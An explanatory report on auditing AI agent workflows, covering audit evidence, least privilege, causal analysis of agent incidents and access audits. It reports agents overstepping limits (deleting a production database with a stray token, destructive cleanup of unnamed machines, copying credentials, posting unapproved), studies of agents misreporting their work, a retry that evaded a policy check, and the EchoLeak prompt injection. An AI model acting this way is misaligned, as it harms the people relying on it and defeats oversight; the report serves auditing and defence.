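# Auditing what an AI workflow did: access control, data provenance and monitoring

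## What an AI workflow is and what an audit of it must establish

An AI workflow is a process in which one or more AI models, software tools, data stores and people together carry out a task. Many workflows contain an agent, which is an AI model that runs in a loop and can choose and carry out actions through tools. An audit establishes afterwards what the workflow did, whether it followed the applicable rules, and who or what was responsible. Accountants and computer security staff have done comparable work for decades, and much of their practice applies to AI workflows. Agents add a component whose next step nobody specified in advance and which also produces fluent descriptions of its own work.

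*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that looks up customer records, queries an outside service, and writes and sends an email on a human operator's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed information it should have left out. For example, customer A might have asked about a late delivery and received customer B's home address and order history. There are many possible explanations. The database query may have returned both customers' rows. The outside service, such as a courier's tracking system, may have returned details of the wrong parcel. The agent may have kept B's details from an earlier task, or the operator may have typed the wrong customer number. Each fault needs a different repair, and an auditor can't tell from the email alone which one occurred.

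### The parts of the workflow and the evidence each one leaves

The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot query a database or send an email by itself. It can only request such actions by producing a tool call, which the harness then executes. The harness is the ordinary code around the model, which also assembles the model's input and stores its history.

A model that runs on a provider's servers leaves little evidence on the company's own machines. The provider may log requests and responses, and typically keeps usage and billing records, according to *FALC* (2026), an inventory and research agenda for AI forensics. These records can at least establish that a request was made at a given time.

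Most of the evidence comes from the harness. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, by running it in a virtual machine, copying the disk after each action and comparing the copies. The most informative record they found was the transcript, the stored text of one agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning. It records each tool call with the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier, and the matching result with the same identifier, a timestamp and an error flag. For customer A's email, such a transcript would show the exact database query and the rows it returned. OpenClaw also writes separate runtime logs, but the version they studied deletes log files older than 24 hours, so they may be gone if a complaint arrives the next day. The software does not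 keep the complete input that the model received at each step, so an investigator has to approximate it from memory files, configuration and earlier messages.

The database, the courier's system and the mail server keep their own logs on machines the harness doesn't control. That independence makes the logs valuable, but it can also make them harder to obtain, since the courier's logs belong to another company. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns that tools may operate outside the agent system's monitoring boundary.

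A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a given account. Configuration files and credential stores show what the agent could have done, and the database's access log shows which account was used. But an auditor wants to know the principal, meaning the person, organisation or account on whose authority the agent acted. If the agent logged in with the operator's own password, the log records only the operator's name, so the auditor cannot use it to tell the agent's queries from the operator's.

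Many agents also keep a memory between tasks. In OpenClaw, this is mainly plain text files, with an optional search index. The leak in the example may well have come through memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Mudgal and colleagues that traced disclosure between users to pooled retrieval, a search over shared storage that returned another user's entries. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) treats this as a structural problem, because the agent stores whatever improves its performance and has no mechanism for separating what is safe to share from what is sensitive to one user. Such a leak can happen without an attacker. The evidence for it is in the memory files and any saved earlier versions.

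The people in the workflow leave messages, approval entries and records of configuration changes. An audit should also establish what each of them could see. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final text to the user and keeps the tool details in the transcript on disk. An employee in a similar position could approve the email without learning that it was based on two customers' rows.

Rerunning the task is a poor substitute for these traces. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs even when they fixed every variable under their control. Given the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw could either create a scheduled job or edit a file of standing tasks.

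### Four weaknesses in the controls

An agent has excessive access when its effective permissions go beyond its task. Effective permissions are everything an agent can do, including through credentials it can find and services it can reach, so the official list of grants may understate them. Excessive access violates least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the permissions its task needs. In the example, the agent needed one customer's record, but its account could read every customer's. Such an agent can also become a confused deputy, a program that a requester gets to use authority the requester lacks on their behalf. The agent would have been a confused deputy if customer A had asked it for B's order history and received it.

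Data flows are unclear when the company lacks provenance, which is a record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. In this case, nobody can tell whether B's address came from the database, the courier or the agent's memory.

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party can both carry out a sensitive action and approve or record it. In the example, this separation is weak if the agent that drafted the email also decided that it was fit to send.

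Monitoring has a gap when relevant actions are not recorded, or when they are recorded but nobody responds. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that are recorded. In the example, customer A told the company about the email, which suggests that the company's monitoring had one of these two gaps.

These weaknesses compound, as a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate illustrates. A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the organisation evaluated the agent's permissions only at initial deployment. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool can then modify contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under the trusted agent's identity. The scenario shows how such a failure could unfold, but it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen.

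### Five questions and a verdict

Nian and colleagues separate three terms that are easily confused. Accountability is the goal, and it is met when an auditor can tell whether the system kept to the policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is the property of a system that creates, keeps and makes available enough reliable evidence for an auditor to reach those findings. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A company can pay for an audit of a workflow that has almost no auditability, but the auditors will not have enough evidence to reach a finding.

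The paper's thesis is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from those definitions, and it does not mean that nobody is responsible for an unrecorded mistake. The company may well owe customer B an apology and compensation whatever its logs contain, but without records it cannot establish which part of the workflow to repair. The more useful part of the paper is its list of five questions that the evidence must support answers to. Each answer fills one slot in a verdict of the form V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

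The raw material is the audit record, a stored entry that gives an action, its time, the component that performed it, the authority behind it and the input it had. Suppose that the company kept good ones, and that its rule forbids any email to one customer after the agent has read another customer's record in the same task. The verdict might then look like this:

| Slot | Question | Entry for customer A's email |
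|---|---|---|
| s | What happened? | The mail tool sent customer A a message containing customer B's address and order history |
| c | In what context? | A policy check had blocked a first draft; the agent changed the content and tried again; an employee approved the second draft |
| ν | Did it comply? | Violation: the agent had read B's record earlier in the task |
| r | Who was responsible? | The mail tool, called by the agent, on the approval of the employee, in a task that the operator set |
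| σ | Can the evidence be trusted? | Yes: the entries are tamper-evident, so a reader can detect any later change to them |

The blocked first draft, which comes from a variant of the paper's example, shows why context has its own slot. An auditor who saw only the database query and the sent email could not tell a clean run from a retry that evaded the check. Similarly, the responsibility slot holds a chain because a log of the mail tool's last call identifies only the immediate executor, not whoever started the task. Even a complete chain does not show how much each link contributed. The employee may have approved carelessly, or may have had no way to see the problem.

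The compliance slot can also be "undecidable", besides "comply" and "violate". If the harness had stored the fact of the database query but not whose record it returned, no number of other entries could show whether the workflow complied, so the fields need to be chosen with care. Whether compliance can be checked also depends on how the rule is worded. Nian and colleagues cover only structural policies, meaning rules that a program can check against the workflow's record. In their view, a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer can't yet be checked this way. The rule in the table can be, because it refers only to reads, sends and customer numbers. It is also cruder, since an email sent after a read of B's record would count as a violation even if it contained nothing from that record.

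The other four answers in the verdict are of little use if someone could have edited the entries without leaving a trace, so the paper uses the last slot to grade the entries' protection on a scale from none to digital signatures.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not completed an audit of this kind on any single deployed system and have no formal proof that five conditions are enough. The scheme is therefore best treated as a checklist with a clear rationale.

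### The agent's account and the records

Asking the agent what it did would be the quickest way to fill in the table, but its answer would be new text generated by the same process whose behaviour is in question. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' plans and final reports with the log of tool calls, which the harness, not the agent, records as the calls happen. The comparison covers 5,851 sessions with real developers, containing 355,942 tool calls. On average, a report referred to about one in eleven actions, and a model that read only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log.

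A summary of some sixty actions should be short, and leaving actions out does not make it false. But the omitted actions may include the query that fetched customer B's record, which is a problem for an auditor. Auditors also can't treat a thin report as a warning sign, because the share of actions it covered did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims lacked support in the log, but drew no conclusion because the model they used as a judge credited the agent far more often than a human reader did.

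In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used human annotation to compare 435 work reports from the same public collection of sessions with the conversation and tool records that preceded them. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. In one case, an agent reported that its repair "ensures tables exist" in a database. The agent had made the edit, but the user restarted the server and met the same errors because the agent's routine was discarding every database command. Yang and colleagues also collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user's challenge. For 56 of these, the records could not establish the relevant state of the work, so an agent's withdrawals and corrections need checking as well as its reports.

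*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled tests in which agents built on twelve models were given sets of files to review. The tasks were feasible, and the agents were not instructed or pressured to hide anything. A single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as seen, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had seen every file.

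*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports, found the same problem in 679 of them (10.3%), where an agent misdescribed its actions. These reports are a self-selected sample, and the other three studies all concern coding agents, so none of these percentages transfers to a customer-service workflow. The studies do show that an agent's final report can't be treated as a record of what it did.

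A model's visible reasoning needs the same caution. Gruber and Hilgert note that providers of several leading models return summaries instead of the verbatim reasoning, so an investigator sees only what the provider chose to release. They also cite evaluations in which models often did not mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

A transcript therefore contains both claims and records. The agent's messages and reasoning are claims, which an auditor can check against the tool calls and results recorded by the harness. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that cross-validate agent reports and system logs. In the example, the agent might report that it looked up the order and replied to the customer, which would be true but wouldn't help the auditor. The harness's entry would contain the query's arguments, the database's log would show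 which account ran it, and the mail server would have the message as sent.

Records also have weaknesses. A success flag from the courier's system shows that the system answered, but not whether it answered about the right parcel. If the agent's account can write to the folder where the harness stores transcripts, the transcripts are no longer independent of the agent. The same guidance therefore advises isolating agents where they cannot write to logs.

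## Incidents blamed on AI, and how to test what caused them

After an agent does damage, the people involved often publish competing explanations within days. A customer blames the AI product, a vendor blames the customer's settings, and the press calls the agent "rogue". Each explanation usually includes a real contributing factor. Four incidents between December 2025 and July 2026 fit this pattern and are documented well enough to test the explanations against each other.

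### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The volume held production data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

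PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave its holder control of the whole account. According to Crane, Railway offered no narrower tokens and gave no warning. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. He concedes that the broadest token was the easiest to choose when creating one. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted to managing domains, which was all PocketOS needed.

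Nobody had a chance to stop the deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes at once. PocketOS had instructed the agent not to take destructive steps unasked, but nothing enforced that instruction.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable. On the Saturday, his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He fell back on a three-month-old backup. Railway had off-site copies, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive was in touch with Crane. Accounts in which three months of bookings were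 permanently lost are therefore out of date.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken, and he published the list as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about details from the chatbot itself. Railway independently confirms the request, the token and the deletion. Only the agent's own text supports the reason it gave, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

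### The Amazon outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, lost a system that customers use to examine their costs. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make changes. Amazon published a rebuttal, and the two accounts compare as follows:

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
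|---|---|---|
| Extent | 13 hours, one system | One service in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
| What Kiro did | Chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | No public description |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as their operator | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | No second person had to approve, though one normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation by default; peer review became mandatory afterwards |
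| Another incident | An earlier outage involved a different Amazon AI tool | It did not affect AWS |
| Cause | Employees: engineers let the agent work without intervention | "User error", not AI |

The dispute over another incident is about which Amazon division it affected. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon.

The accounts broadly agree on permissions. They are also consistent on approval, since Amazon would hardly have introduced mandatory peer review if it had already applied to this change. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* similarly notes that the new safeguards do not fit well with an explanation based on user error alone. Amazon has an interest in the matter because it sells Kiro, and the newspaper's account is limited by its reliance on anonymous sources. The public accounts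 do not establish whether Kiro asked for permission to delete the environment or whether the engineer gave it. Amazon wrote an internal review of the outage, and its records might settle both questions.

### Files deleted by Codex

On 10 July 2026, the AI investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder while using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Codex was doing a cleanup task in a high-autonomy mode when a review sub-agent deleted the files. Shumer stopped the deletion before it finished.

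OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. Willison (2026) quotes the findings of Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex. The deletions were most common when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files an agent can touch) and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to reuse the setting that holds the home folder's location by pointing it to a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. OpenAI also said this shouldn't happen even without those protections, as The Decoder reported, and promised further safeguards.

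Sottiaux's account thus includes both the user's settings and the model's error. OpenAI had already reported, in its system card for GPT-5.6, the model family behind these deletions, that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rates were low. In one internal case, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. In another, it searched hidden credential stores and copied access tokens to a different machine to keep a job running. A different company's model did something similar at PocketOS.

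### Wrong advice at Meta

In the Meta case, a person made the harmful change. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. An employee then followed the inaccurate advice. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that, for almost two hours afterwards, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

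The agent could evidently post to the forum, but no public account suggests that it could change access settings itself. The engineer could have stopped the post if the tool had waited for approval. The employee could have checked the advice, and a second reviewer could have checked the change. Meta's spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have avoided the problem by checking further. The spokesperson also said that the agent took no action besides answering a question, but posting the answer without permission was an action, even if it changed no settings.

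### Removing one condition at a time

The but-for test, used by lawyers, helps to sort out claims that AI caused an incident. An investigator states the harm precisely and lists the conditions that seem to have been needed for it. For each condition, the investigator then asks whether the harm would still have followed if that condition had been absent and the others had stayed the same. If not, the condition was a necessary cause of that particular harm.

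The list of causes depends on how the harm is worded. At PocketOS, the harm could be "the agent deleted the volume" or "customers lost access to their recent bookings". A good backup would not have prevented the deletion, but it could have spared the customers most of the trouble. In the table below, the harm is the customers' loss of access on the Saturday.

| Condition | What happens without it | Necessary? |
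|---|---|---|
| A credential fault in staging | The agent has no problem to fix | Yes |
| The agent chose to delete a volume | It reports the fault and waits | Yes |
| The agent could read the token | It can't make the request, unless it finds another credential | Probably |
| The token allowed deletion of production volumes | Railway refuses the request | Yes |
| Railway carried out the deletion at once | PocketOS, which noticed within minutes, cancels it | Yes |
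| PocketOS had no recent backup it could restore by itself | It restores one on the Friday | Probably |
| PocketOS's instructions forbade destructive steps | The agent deletes the volume anyway | No |

So the token's excessive access and the model's choice of a harmful act were both necessary for the customers to lose their bookings. Evidence for one cause is therefore not evidence against the other, although both sides of these disputes often argue as if it were. The test also doesn't support a split such as "70% access, 30% AI", because removing either cause would have prevented all of the harm.

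The instructions in the last row of the table were a safeguard that was in place but failed. They did not cause the loss, but an auditor who had counted them as a control before the incident would have overestimated how well PocketOS was protected.

Amazon's defence looks weaker under the same test. Amazon said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. That may well be true, and it supports the view that the permissions were a necessary cause. But to show that the AI's involvement was a "coincidence", Amazon would also need to show that an engineer working by hand would probably have deleted the environment too, and it has published no evidence of this. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim is about error rates across many changes, so it could be true even if Kiro's choice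 was necessary for this outage.

For Codex, both conditions again look necessary, but Sottiaux said that the deletions "most commonly" occurred without the protections, so some may have happened with the protections on. An auditor would have to check the settings in each case before calling them a necessary cause of that deletion.

### Where the test can mislead

The result of the test depends on what replaces the condition. Abdelwahab's remedy for PocketOS is a token with the right scope. But if PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, a token limited to the production environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. A prompt to type "DELETE" might not have prevented the deletion, because the agent could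 have typed the word itself.

Removing one condition at a time can miss duplicate causes. Suppose that PocketOS had left the same token in two files. Removing only one copy would not have prevented the harm, so the test would rule out both as causes, even though together they gave the agent its access. Investigators can avoid this error by removing duplicate conditions as a group.

An agent's behavior is harder to test than its permissions. An auditor can establish what a token allows by reading its settings or trying it on a copy of the system. But the same agent can act differently on identical requests, so repeated runs in a safe copy can only estimate how often a different instruction would lead to deletion. They can't establish what the agent would have done on that Friday afternoon.

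The list of missing safeguards also has no end, because someone could always have added one more check. It helps to start with departures from a rule or from normal practice. The missing approval at Amazon was one, since employees said that such changes normally required it. Finding and fixing faults like the one in PocketOS's staging environment is ordinary work, so that fault was not a departure, even though it was as necessary for the incident as the token was. Promising never to have another staging fault would not be a sensible response.

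### Choosing which cause to repair

Once an auditor has found several necessary causes, choosing which to repair first is a practical question. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive shortcut in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and the controls let through a fraction *q* of those attempts. Over *n* tasks, the expected number of harmful acts is *n* × *p* × *q*. If the agent makes such an attempt once in 10,000 tasks, a company that runs 50,000 tasks should expect about five attempts and, with no effective control, about five harmful acts.

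Halving *p* helps as much as halving *q*, but a company can bring *q* close to zero for a particular action by withholding the permission. The supplier's model usually determines *p*, which the company can only estimate. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 suggests that switching to a newer model can raise *p* even if the company changes nothing else. These are good reasons to repair the controls first.

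The model's behaviour still matters, because an agent needs some authority to be useful. A cleanup agent, for example, has to be able to delete files. A sandbox can limit where it deletes, but the agent may choose the wrong files inside the permitted folder. Only the model's judgement, a review or a backup can prevent data loss there.

### Whether Meta's agent was a confused deputy

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that got Copilot to reveal private information. This is an example of a confused deputy, because Copilot could read the information and the outsider could not. Researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it.

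Meta's agent did nothing comparable. An employee changed the access settings, presumably using their own permissions. As far as the public accounts show, the change did not run on the agent's authority, and nobody used the agent to get something they were not entitled to.

One could instead treat the employee as the confused deputy, because the employee used their authority on the suggestion of a program that lacked it. The comparison shows how an agent's text can have effects beyond the agent's permissions. But the term refers to a program, and the usual fix is to check each request against the requester's own authority. That check would not have helped at Meta if the employee was entitled to make the change.

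The but-for test is more useful here. Without the wrong advice, the employee would probably not have made that change. A competent second reviewer might have caught it. It is less clear whether the unapproved post, which gave the story its "rogue agent" headline, made a difference. If the agent had waited for approval, the engineer might have spotted the error, or might have found the answer plausible and posted it. The weakness is therefore better classed as a lack of separation of duties, because one person could apparently expose sensitive data by acting on unverified advice.

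### Three kinds of factor and the evidence for each

The but-for test needs a list of candidate causes, and an investigator can easily leave some out. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for generating the list. It draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error.

*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and harness, which the paper calls scaffolding. *Contextual factors* are specific to one use: the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Excessive access comes under tools. *Cognitive errors* are the failures closest to the harm, which the paper divides into errors in observing, understanding, making decisions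 and carrying out actions. The term describes observable faults in behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The framework also pairs these factors with the information that an investigator needs to check them:

| Factor | Information that helps to identify it | Possible example at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| System | System prompt, harness logs, system documentation, records of changes to the system | A harness that did not block the deletion request |
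| Contextual | User's request, outside information given to the model, each tool's permissions, state and errors | A token with authority over the whole account |
| Cognitive | Model's visible reasoning, responses and actions | Mistaking a production volume for a staging volume |

The model's reasoning, responses and actions are the main evidence for cognitive errors, and can also help identify system and contextual factors. But a model's visible reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions, so conclusions about what an agent "misunderstood" are usually less certain than conclusions about what its access token allowed.

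Distinguishing between types of cognitive error is still worth the effort because the remedy can depend on the type. In EchoLeak, Copilot may have failed to recognise that the hidden instructions came from an outsider, or it may have recognised this and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which from public information, and they list the activity logs, the reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences as the missing evidence. At PocketOS, a clear "production" label might have helped if the agent mistook the volume for a staging volume, but it would have done little if the agent had correctly identified the volume and deleted it anyway.

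The paper acknowledges that some factors fit more than one category and recommends choosing the one that best points to a repair. A more serious limitation for an audit is that none of the three categories is devoted to the organisation. The aviation scheme the paper cites has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. Without a similar level, an investigator could fill in all three categories and still miss the absent second approver in the Amazon outage or the lack of an independent backup at PocketOS. An auditor who uses the framework should add the organisation as a fourth category.

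Public incident databases rarely contain enough information to fill in even the original three. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which usually omit activity logs, system details and information about tools. Such sources are also more likely to cover dramatic failures, so the four cases here can't show what share of incidents stems from excessive access.

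### What a survey can and cannot add

Surveys can include firms whose incidents never made the news. Teleport, which sells access-control software, surveyed 205 security leaders in 2026. Among firms whose AI systems had more privileges than they needed, 76% reported an incident, 4.5 times the rate among the other firms (about 17%).

Chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, even if one of the groups was fairly small. It is harder to rule out other differences between the firms. Those with over-privileged AI may use more AI, which gives them more opportunities for incidents. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 80% of heavy users and 10% of light users have incidents, whatever privileges they grant. Heavy use could then explain the whole gap only if about 94% of the firms with over-privileged AI were heavy users, compared with 10% of the others. That split is possible but seems unlikely,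 so differences in use probably don't explain all of the gap.

Hindsight could explain much more. A firm that has had an incident investigates and may discover that its agent had too much access, while a firm without one may never look and may sincerely report that its privileges are in order. Incidents would then lead firms to report excessive access, even if that access didn't cause them. Firms with poor monitoring may also miss incidents. Teleport has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a remedy for excessive access.

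Even proof that broader access causes more incidents would not show that the models behaved well. Broader access turns more of a model's mistakes into incidents, so we would expect the survey's pattern if access and the model's choices were both necessary causes. A stronger study would cut permissions for a randomly chosen half of a set of similar workflows, then use system logs to count incidents in both halves.

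## Checking what the workflow was able to do

Excessive access is one of the few causes of incidents that a company can find and remove in advance. An access audit finds it by comparing what each agent can do with what its task requires.

An auditor can compare the workflow's permissions with the principle of least privilege, under which each program and user has only the privileges its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed it among eight design principles. Narrow privileges limit the damage from an error and leave fewer programs to examine after a misuse. If only one agent can issue refunds, an auditor investigating an unexplained refund can start with that agent.

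Most agents start far from this standard. By default, they run as a single principal with full access to every connected tool and all the data behind it, according to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025). Companies seem slow to change this. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey that asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers for their two main AI controls. About a quarter chose explicit limits on what an agent may do, the lowest share for any control.

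### The audit, step by step

The auditor begins with a list of every agent and its owner. Teams forget agents they set up as experiments, so it helps to look for them in model providers' bills, service accounts and recently issued keys as well as asking the teams. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio, whom Zorz interviewed, says the owner should be the business leader who approved the use, and that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in production. The auditor also needs the owner to say what the agent's task requires.

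The auditor next lists each agent's credentials: the keys in its configuration, the logins that operators lend it, and the tokens that its tools hold. For each credential, the auditor notes who issued it, when it expires and which other programs use it.

The third step is to work out the agent's effective permissions. The auditor records everything the listed credentials open. If that includes places that store other credentials, such as a settings file or a shared folder, the auditor adds those credentials and records what they open, repeating until a round adds nothing new. The search should also cover services that require no login and other agents that act on request. A permission to create keys or change permissions deserves special attention, because the agent can sometimes use it to get all the others. At PocketOS, such a search could have found the token in the unrelated file before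 the agent did.

Written instructions don't limit what a workflow is able to do. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study of the rule files that developers write for coding agents. In that study, 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness, so nothing enforced them, as at PocketOS.

Suppose the company in the customer-service example has 400 customers, and its records system offers 12 operations on each customer's records, from reading an order to deleting the account. To answer customer A's question, the agent needs only two operations on one customer's records: reading the order and adding a note. Its key allows all 12 operations on all 400 customers, which makes 4,800 combinations of operation and customer. The search then finds a billing key that a developer left in the agent's settings folder. That key allows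 five more operations on every customer, which adds 2,000 combinations and brings the total available to the agent to 6,800.

In the fourth step, the auditor compares this total with what the task needs and what the agent has used. Suppose the logs for the past 90 days show three operations: reading orders, adding notes and, once, changing an address. The other nine operations and the billing key are neither needed nor used, so they can be removed. The auditor needs to find out why the agent changed the address, since it may have been doing a task that nobody wrote down, or it may have overstepped. Usage alone doesn't show what the task needs, because past misuse looks the same in the logs as required work. The logs can also miss legitimate work that comes up once a year, so the auditor has to ask the owner about that too.

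The fifth step is to remove the excess. Each restriction removes a different part of it:

| Restriction, added to those above it | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| None | 6,800 |
| Move the billing key out of the agent's reach | 4,800 |
| Limit the records key to two operations | 800 |
| Limit each task to its own customer | 2 |

The first two restrictions are one-off changes. The last is harder because the right customer changes every few minutes, so the company needs either a new key for each task or a check on each call. It is also the restriction that would have kept customer B's details out of customer A's email. Reading an order and deleting an account count equally in the totals, so an auditor who can't remove everything at once should start with the operations that could do the most harm.

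Finally, the auditor retests from inside the agent's environment, using invented customers. Forbidden actions should now fail, and ordinary tasks should still work. Reading the new settings is not enough, because permissions can overlap. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system for agents in which withdrawing one permission may change nothing if another covers the same resource. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes permissions or adds a tool.

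### Whose permission should count

The operator who set the task in the example also has limits, and an agent should not offer a way around them. A permitted action should therefore lie in the intersection of three sets: what the user, here the operator, may do (*U*), what the agent may do (*A*) and what the task calls for (*T*).

allowed = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Suppose the operator may perform six operations for each of the 100 customers in one region, which makes 600 combinations of operation and customer. After the clean-up, the agent may perform two operations for each of the 400 customers, which makes 800. The task requires two operations on customer A. If A lives in the operator's region, the intersection of these three sets contains both operations. If A lives elsewhere, the intersection is empty and the request should fail, even though the agent's own account could carry it out.

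Shared and inherited credentials break the rule because the records system can only check the credential it receives. If every operator's requests use one agent key, the system checks only *A*, and any operator can reach all 400 customers by asking the agent. If the agent logs in with the operator's password, the system checks only *U*, and the agent can perform all 600 of the operator's combinations during a task that needs two. When the agent hands part of the task to a second agent, the second agent's permissions must also be included in the intersection. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend checking that a delegate's permissions are a subset of the delegating agent's.

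The shared key creates a confused deputy, and the original case shows why this is hard to repair. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of its compiler, a program that translates code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

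Hardy considers having the compiler check file names and rejects the idea, because someone would have to update the check for every new sensitive file. He traces the fault to a program that held authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and couldn't indicate which one it was using. The compiler's code was correct until Tymshare added the permission, which is a good reason to repeat an access audit after every such change.

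Hardy's remedy is a capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass a capability for the output file instead of a name, and so could only pass files they were already authorised to use. Hardy had a commercial interest in this design, since his company sold an operating system built on it. The design still suits the support agent, because the harness could open customer A's record under the operator's authority and give the agent a capability for that record only. The agent could not then request customer B's. The approach works less well if the task is to find out which customer wrote an unsigned complaint, because the agent needs to search before anyone knows which capability to give it.

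In a workflow with several agents, a request may come from another program rather than a person. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulated smart home. A web-browsing agent with no access to the front door sends a message to the agent that controls the lock, and that agent unlocks the door. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

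### Checking every call

Saltzer and Schroeder's principles also include complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. For an agent, the harness would have to check each tool call, including its arguments, before executing it. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of common software for building agents: LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks whether the values in a call are authorised unless the developer adds that check. They may check a value's format, but a stranger's account number would pass if it were correctly formatted.

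In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code redirected a merchant's payouts to an unauthorised account. The same call failed when Mellafe Zuvic put a rule-based check called ScopeGate in front of the tool. The finding concerns defaults in public code, and developers can add their own checks. Stripe's restricted keys also impose some limits, and its servers may impose others that the audit didn't cover. An auditor should ask to see any added check and test it.

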